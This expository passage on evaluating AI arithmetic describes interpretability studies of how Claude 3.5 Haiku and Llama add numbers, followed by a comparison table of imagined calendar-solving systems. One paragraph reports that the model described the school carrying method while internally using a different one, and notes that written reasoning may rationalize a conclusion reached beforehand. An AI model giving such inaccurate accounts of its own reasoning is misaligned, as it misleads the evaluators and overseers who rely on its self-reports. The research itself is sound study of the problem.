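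Researchers can sometimes see which method a network uses. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the network with a stand-in made of *features*, patterns of activity that people can often interpret, and traced which features influenced which others. They then tested their findings by strengthening or suppressing those features in the real model and checking for the predicted effect.

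When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer: features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path handles only the last digits, and a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to a feature for "ends in 5". The network then combines the two results. If the estimate is within four of 92, the sum lies between 88 and 96, and the only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95.

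The researchers also asked the model how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is the school method, but they found that the model had used the same two paths to get that answer. They suggest that it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a separate process that gave it no insight into its own method. An evaluator therefore can't find out how a system works just by asking it. In its plain-language account of the research, Anthropic raises the same doubt about reasoning that a model writes out step by step, which may be a plausible argument for a conclusion it has already reached.

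The best evidence that such an odd method doesn't count against the model's ability to add is how widely the model uses it. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end, and in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the model could find the year of volume 36 by adding 36 to 1959 to get 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model also used 4 + 5 as a step in calculating (4 + 5) × 3, and answered 27.

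In these examples the model applied its method to unfamiliar-looking material, when nobody had mentioned addition, and as part of larger tasks. We would look for the same things when judging whether a person can add. The method's strangeness matters only if it limits which sums the model can do, and for long numbers it might. Estimating a ten-digit sum to within four means working out almost the whole sum, so the network would need further paths for the middle digits. An evaluator has to test longer numbers to find out whether it has them.

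Llama also does arithmetic differently from people, and it uses the same method for several kinds of addition. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's neurons, that help to add plain numbers, days, months and hours. Separate groups of these neurons track the sum's remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and larger numbers, and the remainders together identify the answer. Switching off all 28 neurons cut the model's accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent.

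Internal evidence can also mislead. Llama's representations of the days of the week form a circle, which looks well suited to calculating weekdays, but Feucht and colleagues found no sign of the circle at the point where the model combines the day with the interval. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that GPT-2 has circular representations too, yet does little better than chance on weekday sums. To show that a structure matters, researchers have to change it and see the answer change. Lindsey and colleagues also got a satisfying explanation from the tracing method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

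### When the tests disagree

The table gives the results for the imagined systems and for the model that writes its own program. The results for that model rest on the generous assumption that it always recognizes when it needs a program and always writes it correctly.

| Test | Stored calendar | Counting in writing | Engineer's program | Model's own program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question, *N* about 100 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
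| Nine-day week, *N* about 100 | 11% | 90% | 11% | 100% |
| *N* about 10,000 | No answer | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Clinic problem | 14% | 90% | 14% | 100% |
| Aid removed, *N* about 100 | 14% | 75% | 14% | 14% |
| Who supplied the method | Engineer (every answer) | Engineer (one instruction) | Engineer (the formula) | Model |

Counting in writing is the worst of the four on ordinary questions. It does much better than the engineer's program on the nine-day week and the clinic problem, but much worse when *N* is large. A total of the tests passed would hide these differences. A bank that calculates when 30-year loans fall due needs correct answers for large *N* and will never encounter a nine-day week, while a novelist with an invented calendar needs correct answers for unusual weeks but not for large *N*.

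The last column shows why removing the aid is not enough as a test on its own. Without their aids, the model that writes its own program and the model with the calendar both score 14 per cent, even though the first can adapt to weeks of any length and the second can only look up dates.

Passing every test separately isn't conclusive either. A scaffold could have the model count in writing for unusual weeks and for problems like the clinic's, and call the engineer's program when *N* is large. It would score at least 90 per cent on each of the first four rows. But on questions that combine a nine-day week with 10,000 days, it would score only about 11 per cent, because counting would be too error-prone and the program would divide by the wrong number. A system with a single general method should handle both changes at once, so evaluators should test changes in combination as well as one at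 a time.

When a system fails, the size of the repair is informative. The engineer can adapt the program to the nine-day week by changing one number and adding two names, while the calendar needs a new entry for nearly every date. In both cases a person has to notice the problem and fix it, whereas the model that writes its own program makes the change itself.
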